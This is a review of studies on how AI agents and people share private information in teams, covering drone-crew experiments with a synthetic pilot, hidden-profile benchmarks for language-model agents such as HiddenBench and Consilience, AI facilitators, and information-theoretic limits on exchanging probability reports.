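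Mu and colleagues also used two games in which agents cross a small grid without blocking each other, and a version of the cooking game Overcooked. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and each pairing had 30 runs. In the table, a failed run counts as the maximum number of steps.

| | Depths differ by one | Same depth, or differ by two |
|---|---|---|
| A-or-B game, points out of 75 | 75 | 0 |
| First grid game, steps (maximum 30) | 6 | 23–30 |
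| Second grid game, steps (maximum 30) | 7–8 | 30 |
| Overcooked, steps (maximum 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

The A-or-B scores are for agents that remembered only the previous round. The mismatched pairs scored up to 22 when agents kept a count of all their partner's past choices.

The differences are huge, but the A-or-B game is a poor test of depth itself. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, just as a depth-0 agent does. The pair needs one agent to switch and the other to stay, and a rule set in advance, such as "the robot gives way", would work just as well. Matching also mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. Mismatched pairs then scored 41 to 66 points, and matched pairs scored 47 to 74.

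An agent doesn't usually know how deeply its partner reasons, so Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates this during play. It simulates partners at depths 0, 1 and 2 and tracks which simulation best predicts the real partner. One version always uses the simulation with the fewest mistakes. Another, called Hedge, chooses at random but favors simulations that have made fewer mistakes. Both scored at least 70 points in the A-or-B game with partners of fixed depth. But when paired with a copy of itself, the first version scored 0, while Hedge scored 68. Identical agents that learn from the same failures can keep changing their choices at the same time, and some randomness breaks the pattern.

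These games made prediction unusually easy. The fixed-depth partners used the same model and reasoning method as the simulations, so one simulation was always a near copy of the partner. In Overcooked games with a wider mix of partners, including some not based on language models, the adaptive agents averaged 48 to 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-depth agents and 49 for an older agent trained by reinforcement learning. No player in these games lacked information about the task, so there was nothing to ask or tell.

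Mu and colleagues' results suggest another possible reason why prediction failed in the household tasks. Szlatincsán and colleagues always switched prediction on for both agents, so each may have waited for the other. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the robot and the human had different abilities and housework can usually be divided in several ways. A simple test of this explanation would be to have only the robot predict.

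## A drone crew whose AI pilot must volunteer information

Unlike the household agents, an AI pilot in a series of simulated drone flights worked with two people and had to decide what was worth telling them. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared crews with this pilot to all-human crews. Over a whole mission, the crews with the AI pilot scored about as well as crews with a novice human pilot, but they handled each target less efficiently. The researchers attributed this to the AI pilot, which could communicate but did not anticipate what its crewmates needed.

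The pilot predates today's language models, so its scores don't indicate what AI can do now. The experiment is still useful because the researchers counted how often crews asked for information and how often they volunteered it.

### What each crew member knew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the task in detail. Three crew members fly a drone to a series of waypoints and photograph the targets among them. They communicate only by text chat, and each has information that the others lack.

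| Role | What this member knows | What this member needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | The route, and the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint | Whether the last photo was good |
| Pilot | The drone's heading, speed and altitude | The next waypoint and its limits, and the height and speed the camera needs |
| Photographer | The camera settings, and whether a photo is good | The drone's speed and altitude |

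For each target, the navigator should first tell the pilot about the waypoint. The pilot and photographer then agree on a speed and altitude, and the photographer finally tells both crewmates whether the photo worked.

Because this sequence repeats at every target, each member can work out who will need what and when. The National Academies committee describes this as a benefit of shared mental models, or a similar understanding of the task and each other's roles. Volunteering information also saves time. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, Cooke and colleagues found that recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message. Asking a question and getting an answer would therefore take about 21 seconds, not counting typing, while the drone kept flying. A volunteered message would take half as long. Crews with shorter delays also scored higher.

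All-human crews seem to learn to volunteer information with practice. In another of the team's experiments, questions about a crewmate's status fell from 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, while volunteered status updates rose. The fall in questions was only marginally significant.

### An AI, a novice and an expert

In the main experiment, 30 crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten crews had an AI pilot, ten had a novice and ten had an expert. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the AI pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. The AI pilot had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The novice pilots were ordinary participants. The expert was one of the experimenters, who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

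Observers sorted the crews' messages into types. Status updates are a form of pushing (sharing), while inquiries about a crewmate's status and repeated requests are forms of pulling (asking).

| | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (higher is better) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
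| Status updates per mission | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests per mission | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The difference in team score between the AI and novice crews could easily be due to chance. The expert's crews did best on every measure of performance. Their odds of successfully handling a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the AI crews.

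Before the experiment, the AI pilot averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple simulated crewmates, better than the novices did. With real people it averaged 608. Part of the drop came from technical trouble in four missions, when the pilot stopped interacting with its crewmates even when their messages were clear and timely. The researchers had to estimate the missing team scores statistically. The AI pilot's scores also varied about three times as much as the novices', so some very bad flights probably pulled the average down.

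### Did the AI's crews ask more than they told?

Crews with the AI pilot sent fewer status updates and made fewer inquiries than the other crews. Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the AI pilot did more pulling than pushing, but the published counts don't show that. These crews sent about 15 status updates per mission and made fewer than six inquiries.

Cooke and colleagues also take it as a sign of coordination not maturing that inquiries didn't decline over time in the AI's crews, while they did in the others. But the AI's crews made fewer inquiries in their first mission than the novice crews made in their last, so their inquiries had little room to fall. The repeated requests are better evidence of trouble, although even the AI's crews averaged fewer than one per mission.

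The expert's crews, which performed best, both asked for and volunteered the most information, partly because the expert's script included questions. The expert also flew the drone better than the novices, so the experiment can't show how much of the crews' advantage came from well-timed messages.

The AI pilot's limited English may also have affected the counts. The researchers gave its crewmates message templates and asked them to avoid abbreviations and misspellings. The navigator was supposed to put a waypoint's name, type, limits and radius into a single message of about five short sentences. Crews that follow such advice will send fewer messages, even if they share as much information. The instructions gave "A>3000" as an example of what not to write, but a current language model would have much less trouble with such a terse message.

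### How one quiet pilot could change a crew

The researchers' explanation is that the AI pilot knew what it needed for its own job but had little grasp of what its crewmates needed or when. Suppose the photographer can't take a picture until the drone is above 3,000 feet. A pilot who anticipates this will report the altitude during the approach. If the pilot only answers questions, the photographer has to ask at every target or wait and hope. The crew is then less likely to develop the habit of sending information early, since one of its three members never volunteers any. The researchers later called this kind of influence entrainment, in which one member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's.

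The expert seems to have had the opposite effect. Cooke and colleagues think the expert's timely messages trained the other two without explicit teaching. Only the expert's crews improved their team scores over the missions, while the scores of the AI's crews fell. This pattern fits the explanation. But the published message counts cover the whole crew, so a quiet pilot would lower the total even if the two people behaved as they would with any other pilot.

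People might also communicate differently just because they believe a crewmate is a machine. Cooke's team tested this with 20 crews that all had a human pilot, telling half of them that the pilot was a computer. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported early observations that crews ignored the supposed computer and wrote to it tersely. In the full results, however, the two groups sent similar numbers of messages and had nearly identical team scores, 256 with the supposed computer and 259 with the acknowledged human. People also liked the supposed computer more. The deception may not have worked very well, since 90% of those told the pilot was a computer later said they had suspected a human, but the question was leading, so the true figure is unclear.

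Believing that a teammate is an AI has mattered more in other tasks. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with a supposed AI member did worse than human-only teams, even though a human expert secretly controlled the "AI". The difference was larger when the task was harder.

### What people want an AI teammate to tell them

In *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams*, Schelble and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about imaginary teams in which an AI shared information to explain itself, back up teammates, keep them aware of the situation, or add to the team's memory. In the drone task, keeping teammates aware could mean reporting a new target, and adding to the team's memory could mean reminding the photographer of an altitude limit that the navigator mentioned ten minutes earlier.

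Situation updates and memory support had the strongest effects on people's attitudes and on how well they expected teammates to understand the task and each other. Much of the effect depended on how people felt about the AI as a teammate, with those who felt more positive expecting better shared understanding. The survey can't establish that the positive feelings came before the expectations. Respondents also only imagined the teammate, so they didn't have to read its messages while doing a job.

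What people like may also differ from what helps them. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), sharing beliefs about teammates' goals made collaboration feel better but did not improve performance. A follow-up to the survey, *Should AI Teammates Give All the Answers?*, provides some evidence of real benefits, which Schelble (2025) summarizes in *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams*. When an AI joined a team's strategy discussions, it improved situational awareness and objective performance, and it helped more later in the team's life. Schelble and his colleagues also found that an AI that supported the team's memory made teams more likely to overcome system failures.

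A survey can identify what people generally want, but an AI teammate has to judge what information one person lacks at a particular moment. In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) propose that an agent keep separate records of what it knows, what its teammate probably knows, and what it believes they share. In their example, an agent and a human operator are monitoring an airspace. The agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown plane, but the operator orders the aircraft to go on patrol.

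The operator may not have noticed the unknown plane, in which case the agent should mention it. Or the operator may know that other forces have already targeted the plane and assume that it will soon be gone. In that case, the agent lacks a fact and should ask. Wray and colleagues expected their three records to help an agent distinguish such cases even though the order is the same, but they only proposed this and did not report a test.

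### When an AI volunteers too much

Wray and colleagues note that people can't absorb a long list at once and may forget a detail after a few minutes, limits that an agent with a perfect memory could easily overlook. The National Academies committee recommends tailoring information to each role to prevent overload. People could still look up what their teammates are seeing, but it wouldn't always be in front of them.

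A badly timed message can also cause mistakes. In an example from the drone crews' instructions, the navigator describes the next waypoint in two messages. Between them, the photographer asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet for the current target. The pilot may apply this limit to the next waypoint, and will then be confused when the navigator says in the second message there are no restrictions.

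The number of messages explains the crews' difficulties less well. In the experiment with the supposed computer pilot, crews that sent more messages tended to score lower, but with only 20 crews the correlation of −0.34 could be due to chance. Crews in trouble also have more to discuss, so their difficulties may have led to the extra messages. The expert's crews in the main experiment sent a status update about every 94 seconds and did better than everyone else.

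Language models can produce far more text than the old pilot could. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three people had five minutes to discuss how to allocate money to charity. Groups without an AI averaged 15 messages per round. Facilitators based on GPT and Gemini wrote more and longer messages than one based on Claude Haiku, and the people in their groups wrote less. People in Haiku's groups wrote slightly more than those in groups without an AI, yet people liked Haiku least. Designers who rely only on user ratings could choose an AI that leaves less room for contributions from the people who hold the missing facts.

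An AI doesn't always have this effect. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant change in how many messages learners sent or how evenly they took part. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language-model facilitator led groups to share an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one.

Trust affects whether volunteered information helps. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) found that low-performing drone crews trusted a simulated AI teammate less than other crews did. Distrust may have hurt their performance, or they may have lost trust because they were performing badly.

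Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, put 215 people into 81 teams, some with a ChatGPT-based member. The teams had to choose the best of several options, and no person had enough facts to identify it alone. Teams whose AI held all the relevant facts made more accurate decisions than human-only teams. When the AI held only some of the facts, as a real teammate usually would, the teams did no better than human-only teams. People in those teams tended to mistrust the AI and used its information poorly.

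## Groups whose members hold different facts

The teams in Zercher and colleagues' study worked on a hidden profile, a group task in which the facts everyone holds favor a wrong option, but pooling the facts that individual members hold alone reveals the right one. Unlike a Minecraft player who lacks a recipe and knows that something is missing, each member has enough facts to reach a confident but wrong answer.

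Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give the example of three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing, so anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each also knows two more facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore has three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they shared everything, each would learn four new facts for A and none for B.

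In one experiment, students met in groups of four to choose a candidate for student president. The best candidate had eight strengths and four faults, while his two rivals had four of each. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of groups chose him. In the other groups, each student read about all of his faults but only two of his strengths. Only 18% of these groups chose him, even though the researchers had warned the students that their information might differ. In one version, discussion strengthened the mistake, raising the share of students who favored the same rival from 61% to 75%.

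A fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up partly because more members can mention it. Suppose each of four members independently has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 0.3 chance of coming up, compared with 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76 for a fact that all four know. Stasser and Titus also argue that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which is the wrong one in a hidden profile.

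Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. They found that groups whose members held different facts discussed far more shared than unshared information, and were much less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all started with every fact.

### Three destinations and four private facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language-model agents. In one of them, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate after heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

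| Destination | What all four leaders know | What single leaders know | What follows from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Its hotels have supplies. | Leader 1: the river is just below the bridge. Leader 2: a dam upstream is about to release water. | The bridge will flood. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. It offers shelter and volunteers. | Leader 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Leader 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck. | The tunnel is blocked. |
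| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing | The driveway is still open. |

North Hill looks like the worst destination at first because it is the only one with known problems, but when the leaders pool their facts, they learn that it is the only one they can reach.

Each private fact is useful only when combined with another leader's, which makes it hard for a leader to see that theirs is relevant. Leader 3 knows only that a truck was heading to a tunnel, which is nothing unusual. Telling leader 4, who has heard about the fire, would rule out East Town, but leader 3 doesn't know about the fire and so can't tell that the truck matters to leader 4. Kate was in the same position with her mushrooms, since her fact mattered only when combined with something in Dan's recipe.

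Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 wrote another 200, and the researchers kept 57 of them. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time when given every fact and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's facts.

### How far discussion closes the gap

The agents took turns writing messages of one or two sentences and then voted. Nobody told them that their facts might differ. Across 15 models, an average of 30.1% of agents chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given every fact (the full-information condition). Most of the failures were therefore not due to difficult reasoning.

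Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents chose correctly, depending on the model. Discussion usually helped, but how much it helped varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% correct after discussion, compared with 98% when its agents had every fact. Discussion did not help GPT-5 Nano agents. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

The researchers also gave the three tasks they had written to 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes. Each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another dollar if the whole group was correct. The table shows the share of individuals who chose correctly.

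| | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had every fact, but worse than people after a discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Three tasks are too few to show that people are generally better at pooling facts, and the people did poorly too.

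### Finding the fault in the discussion

Li and colleagues then varied the discussion to find out what was going wrong, mostly with GPT-4.1 on those three tasks. Adding rounds of discussion did little for accuracy, which rose from 0.108 with five rounds to 0.233 with 15, then fell to 0.133 with 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the drop between 15 and 20 rounds is small enough to be due to chance.

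Larger groups did worse. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51% of the time in groups of three, 32% in groups of four and only 2% in groups of seven. Some decline is unavoidable in tasks that require every private fact. If members share each fact with probability 0.8, a group of three shares all of its facts 51% of the time and a group of seven only 21%. The actual fall was steeper, but there were only five tasks for groups of seven, and these may have been harder in other ways.

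Instructions helped more. Telling agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 0.200 to 0.367, and telling them to share everything raised it to 0.467, though asking them to be cooperative left it at 0.200. Some of the original silence was therefore reasonable, because an agent that believes everyone has the same list has no reason to recite it. The students in 1985 all knew that their information might differ, but the agents did not until they were told.

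Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.233 to 0.492 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.889 to 0.306.

The most informative tests used 18 tasks to examine whether agents were failing to state their facts or failing to combine facts that others had stated. In the forced-disclosure test, every agent's first message automatically included everything it knew. In another test, an extra agent summarized the discussion after each round. A third test used a two-stage discussion. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two important facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

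| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.037 | 0.173 |
| With a secretary | 0.241 | 0.713 |
| Exchange, then decide | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Forced disclosure | 0.926 | 0.982 |

GPT-4.1 agents could combine the facts once they had them, so their main problem was not sharing them. The secretary helped them little because it could summarize only what they had already said. The summaries helped Gemini 2.5 Flash agents a lot, so those agents must have been stating facts they weren't using.

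The size of these gains depends on the strangely low starting accuracies in the table, 4% for GPT-4.1 agents and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. On the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 agents were right about 34% of the time after an ordinary discussion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 55% of the time. The gains are large even when measured against these higher figures.

The two-stage discussion also suits how these tasks are built. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write private facts that count against the option everyone first prefers, so asking why that option might be wrong leads agents directly to the facts they should share. In a task where the group's first preference is right, the same question could bring out misleading facts.

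All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But two later studies found the same problem in newer DeepSeek models.

### Choosing who speaks next

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a program of that name that manages a discussion without seeing the private facts. At every turn, each agent reports how probable it considers each option. The program reduces the state of the discussion to six numbers: the group's uncertainty (H), the disagreement among agents (D), how far the last message repeated earlier ones (R), how much new evidence it added (G), the length of the discussion (C), and a penalty for confidence without much evidence (P). It combines them into a score, with fixed weights α, where lower is better:

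J = α_H H + α_D D + α_R R − α_G G + α_C C + α_P P

The program then asks an agent to do one of four things: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or share what it knows if it has said little. The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. This is a very simple partner model. The program has no information about what each agent is holding back, so it treats the quietest agent as the one holding back the most.

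Before a request takes effect, the program tries all four requests on copies of the discussion. A request's regret is the J it leads to minus the lowest J among the four. If the regret of the program's first choice is above a threshold ε, the program uses the request with the lowest J instead. It sets ε from earlier discussions so that the regret of its first choice in a given round stays within ε with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a chosen error rate, not one of the weights.

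Babu and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the request. The table shows the simplest, a set of fixed rules, which had the highest average accuracy on HiddenBench.

| | Agents speak in fixed order | Every fact, no discussion | Consilience with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.354 | 0.610 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.384 | 0.907 | 0.956 |
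| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.431 | 0.954 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy rose from below 50% to 100%, so a newer model still needed help to bring out facts that it could easily use. The probability guarantee seems to have contributed little, since the fixed rules averaged 0.82 on the same models without it. It also applies only to the score J and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the request to agents that had said little.

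For 11 of the 12 models, Consilience did better than giving every agent all the facts. This may be partly because the fully informed agents voted without discussion, while the others could work through the evidence over several messages. A fairer test would let the fully informed agents talk too.

The program needs a lot of computation. With four agents, trying four requests takes at least 20 language model calls per turn, because the program generates four messages and asks all four agents for their beliefs after each. The length term C leaves out this computation because it counts only the words in the discussion. HiddenBench also gives every agent exactly one private fact, so the quietest agent always has something to add. In a real team, a quiet member may have nothing to say, and asking would only interrupt them.

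### When the private facts mislead

HiddenBench can't show whether agents should favor private facts in general, because its private facts are always the useful ones. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with notes from discussions in which every agent had stated all its facts. A small Qwen model chose correctly 91% of the time when it read only the private facts, 6% when it read only the shared facts, and 35% when it had no notes.

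They therefore built 60 decisions in which they could change who knew what without changing the facts. In one, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier, and the best is Ostrava Clinical. Its rival, Hallum Diagnostics, has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Notes that mention the inspections but omit the slow repair response would favor Hallum without containing anything false.

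Each decision has five useful facts, three misleading facts that are true but favor a rival option, and four irrelevant facts. Each set can be shared or private, which gives eight versions of every decision and 480 tasks in total. The researchers then tested rules for choosing which facts to keep in short notes.

One rule was to keep the facts that the fewest agents had stated. With this rule, the Qwen model and a small Llama model reached 90% to 97% accuracy when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 40% when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones were private. Averaged over all versions, the rule did no better than picking facts at random.

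Keeping facts that were on topic worked better on average, but it lowered performance by 20 to 32 percentage points in the classic hidden profile. A fact about Hallum's safety record is on topic whether or not it leads to the right supplier. Performance depended on the balance of useful and misleading facts kept in the notes, which neither rule took into account.

The models also gave extra weight to facts that the notes attributed to many agents, even though four agents who received the same fact from the same source are no better evidence for it than one. In the classic hidden profile, removing the names from notes that contained every fact raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy from 73% to 97%. But when the widely held facts were the useful ones, removing the names lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 11 points.

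Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. The groups voted correctly in 24% to 32% of discussions, depending on the model, although the same models were right 62% to 90% of the time when they had every fact. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted only close matches to the original wording, but the discussions certainly contained little evidence. A model that read the full transcript was right 26% of the time, compared with 36% for one that read nothing. Agents often stated a preference without giving the fact behind it.

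Asking agents to give their evidence before recommending anything raised the Llama model's accuracy from the transcript by 31 points but had no detectable effect on Qwen's. The researchers ran DeepSeek without its reasoning mode. Neither they nor Babu and colleagues tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may share more without being asked.

### An AI facilitator with no facts of its own

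In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an AI facilitator got groups of people to share about three more facts but did not improve their decisions. The experiment put 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision makers, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. With each favorable fact counted as +1 and each unfavorable one as −1, the full set of 30 facts gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each person saw only 14 or 15 facts, and on every person's list Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

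Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message saying that people might have different information and should share it. Others had a human or an AI facilitator. The facilitators had no facts about the cities and were told to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. The AI facilitator, based on GPT-4o, posted about every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. It addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, for example to point out that they hadn't said anything yet. Human facilitators addressed a particular person in 25% of theirs.

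| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Eldoron led on the facts mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI facilitator did harm. With 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 points to a gain of about 6, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least from this facilitator.

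### Why three more facts changed so little

The extra facts barely changed the balance of evidence. The facts mentioned favored Eldoron in 63% of groups with the AI and 60% of groups without help. If the 2.9 extra facts were spread evenly over the three cities and were typical of each, Eldoron's lead over Myloria would grow by only about 0.4 points, because Eldoron's facts average +0.6 and Myloria's +0.2. When every fact is known, the lead is 4 points.

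The number of facts a group mentions includes facts that several members already had. But *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information the members discussed. A facilitator that gets people to repeat what everyone has read will raise the number of facts mentioned without helping the group.

A bigger problem was that groups didn't use the facts they had. In the groups with the AI, the facts mentioned favored Eldoron 63% of the time, but it was chosen only 23% of the time. Facts about Myloria, the city everyone had first preferred, also seemed to carry more weight. The odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria were about 1.5 times as high with each extra point for Eldoron, and about half as high with each extra point for Myloria. These are correlations, but they are consistent with people judging new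 facts in light of their first choice.

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested that idea by removing the discussion. The task was to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, and three lists together contained all the facts. Some people read one list, chose a candidate, and then received the other two lists. Only 25% of them ended up with the right candidate. Of those who received all three lists at once, without making a first choice, 78% were right. Only one of the 15 groups whose members had to exchange the facts by talking chose the right candidate.

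The two individual conditions had only 16 to 18 people each, but the difference between them is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The researchers estimate that almost half of groups would fail even after exchanging every fact. If one correct member were enough to persuade a group of three, about the same share would fail, since all three would be wrong 0.75³ = 42% of the time.

The closest human equivalent of forced disclosure is having people choose first and then giving them every fact. People succeeded 25% of the time under this condition, whereas GPT-4.1 agents forced to disclose their facts in HiddenBench succeeded 93% of the time. The agents' difficulty was mainly in stating facts, so forced disclosure removed it. People also have difficulty stating facts, but they tend to keep their first choice even after hearing the facts against it.

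The facilitator also didn't force disclosure. It added about three facts out of 30, while forced disclosure put all of them into the first round. The facts also differed in kind. A blocked tunnel rules out East Town however good its shelter is, but easy public transportation is only one point in Eldoron's favor. People can hear several facts like that and still prefer Myloria.

An AI facilitator might therefore help more by collecting everyone's facts before anyone chooses a favorite. It would have to start early, because most people in these experiments had a favorite as soon as they read their own list.

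## What a message has to contain

Some of the HiddenBench agents kept facts to themselves, and others didn't use the facts they heard. Communication can also fail when everyone is honest and careful, if the message format leaves out something the decision requires. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates these problems into sufficiency, selection, and utilization. A format is sufficient if it can preserve the information that the joint decision requires. Selection means choosing the right facts to send, and utilization means using them correctly once they arrive.

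Chu and Shen designed tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible prediction. They recorded which facts reached the agent making the final prediction and compared its answers with the same model's answers when it had all the information. Most of the experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B.

### Two correct reports that reveal nothing

Suppose one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each connector is equally likely to be type A or type B, independently of the other. The agents have to decide whether the two match, and each reports how likely it thinks a match is.

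The first agent sees an order for type A. The delivery is type A with probability 0.5, so the agent reports 50%. It would also have reported 50% for an order of type B, and the same reasoning applies to the agent that sees the delivery.

| Ordered | Delivered | Match? | The two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | 50%, 50% |
| A | B | No | 50%, 50% |
| B | A | No | 50%, 50% |
| B | B | Yes | 50%, 50% |

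Both reports are correct, but they are identical in all four cases, so nobody, including a more capable model, can tell from them which case is real. If the agents instead name the types they saw, which takes one bit each, they know the answer for certain.

More rounds of reporting wouldn't help. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes an equivalent case with two private coin flips. Both people announce 50%, so they agree immediately and have no reason to change their estimates. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) likewise warns that ideal reasoners can agree on an estimate far from the one they would reach by sharing all their information.

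Chu and Shen call the information that a set of probability reports leaves out the reporting loss:

Δ_P = I(Y; U | S, P\*) = H(Y | S, P\*) − H(Y | S, U)

Y is the outcome, U is all the private evidence, S is what everyone knows, and P\* is the list of probabilities the agents would report if they made no mistakes. H is the remaining uncertainty about Y. The reporting loss is how much someone who already had the shared information and everyone's exact probability could still learn about Y from the private evidence. After the two connector reports, Y is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit). After the agents name the types, it is zero. The reports therefore lose all 0.69 nats that could be learned from the private evidence.

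A fuller version of the task added capacity and temperature ratings that the product had to meet, along with irrelevant details such as the color of a folder. When the agents reported probabilities, the combined forecast was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed the specifications to a Qwen model, the model was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from sharing probabilities instead of specifications.

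Even 44 is less impressive than it looks, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible. Answering "incompatible" every time would be right 72% of the time, about as often as the combined forecast. The reports made the forecast's confidence more accurate but did little or nothing to improve its yes-or-no answers.

### When probabilities are enough

Suppose three agents each read a different sensor on a machine that is either faulty or working. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and the sensors' errors are independent given the machine's state. Each agent's probability that the machine is faulty then contains everything its reading can contribute, so the reporting loss is zero.

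The team still has to combine the reports correctly, because evidence that everyone has seen affects every report. For n agents, Bayes' rule gives:

logit(P_joint) = Σ logit(P_i) − (n − 1) logit(P_S)

P_i is agent i's probability, P_S is the probability based on the shared evidence alone, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The team multiplies the n agents' odds together, then divides by the shared odds n − 1 times.

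Suppose a fault initially has a 50% chance, and all three agents know that an inspection, which is right 75% of the time, found a fault. The odds of a fault are now 3 to 1. Each agent's own sensor then indicates that the machine is working, which multiplies that agent's odds by 3/7. Each agent now has odds of 9/7 and reports a 56% chance of a fault. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives (9/7)³ = 2.13, or 68%, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives 0.24, or 19%, the correct probability given all the evidence.

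With this correction, the Qwen models' reports produced the ideal forecast for all 32 patterns of readings. Chu and Shen then gave each of two agents a sensor reading and half of a code that meant nothing without the other half. In nine versions of this task, the larger model's penalty for exchanging probabilities instead of facts was within 0.02 nats of the calculated reporting loss. This close match is partly to be expected, because any model that reports exact probabilities and interprets the facts perfectly would have the calculated penalty. The smaller model made mistakes both in reporting probabilities and in interpreting facts, and its penalty matched the calculation much less closely.

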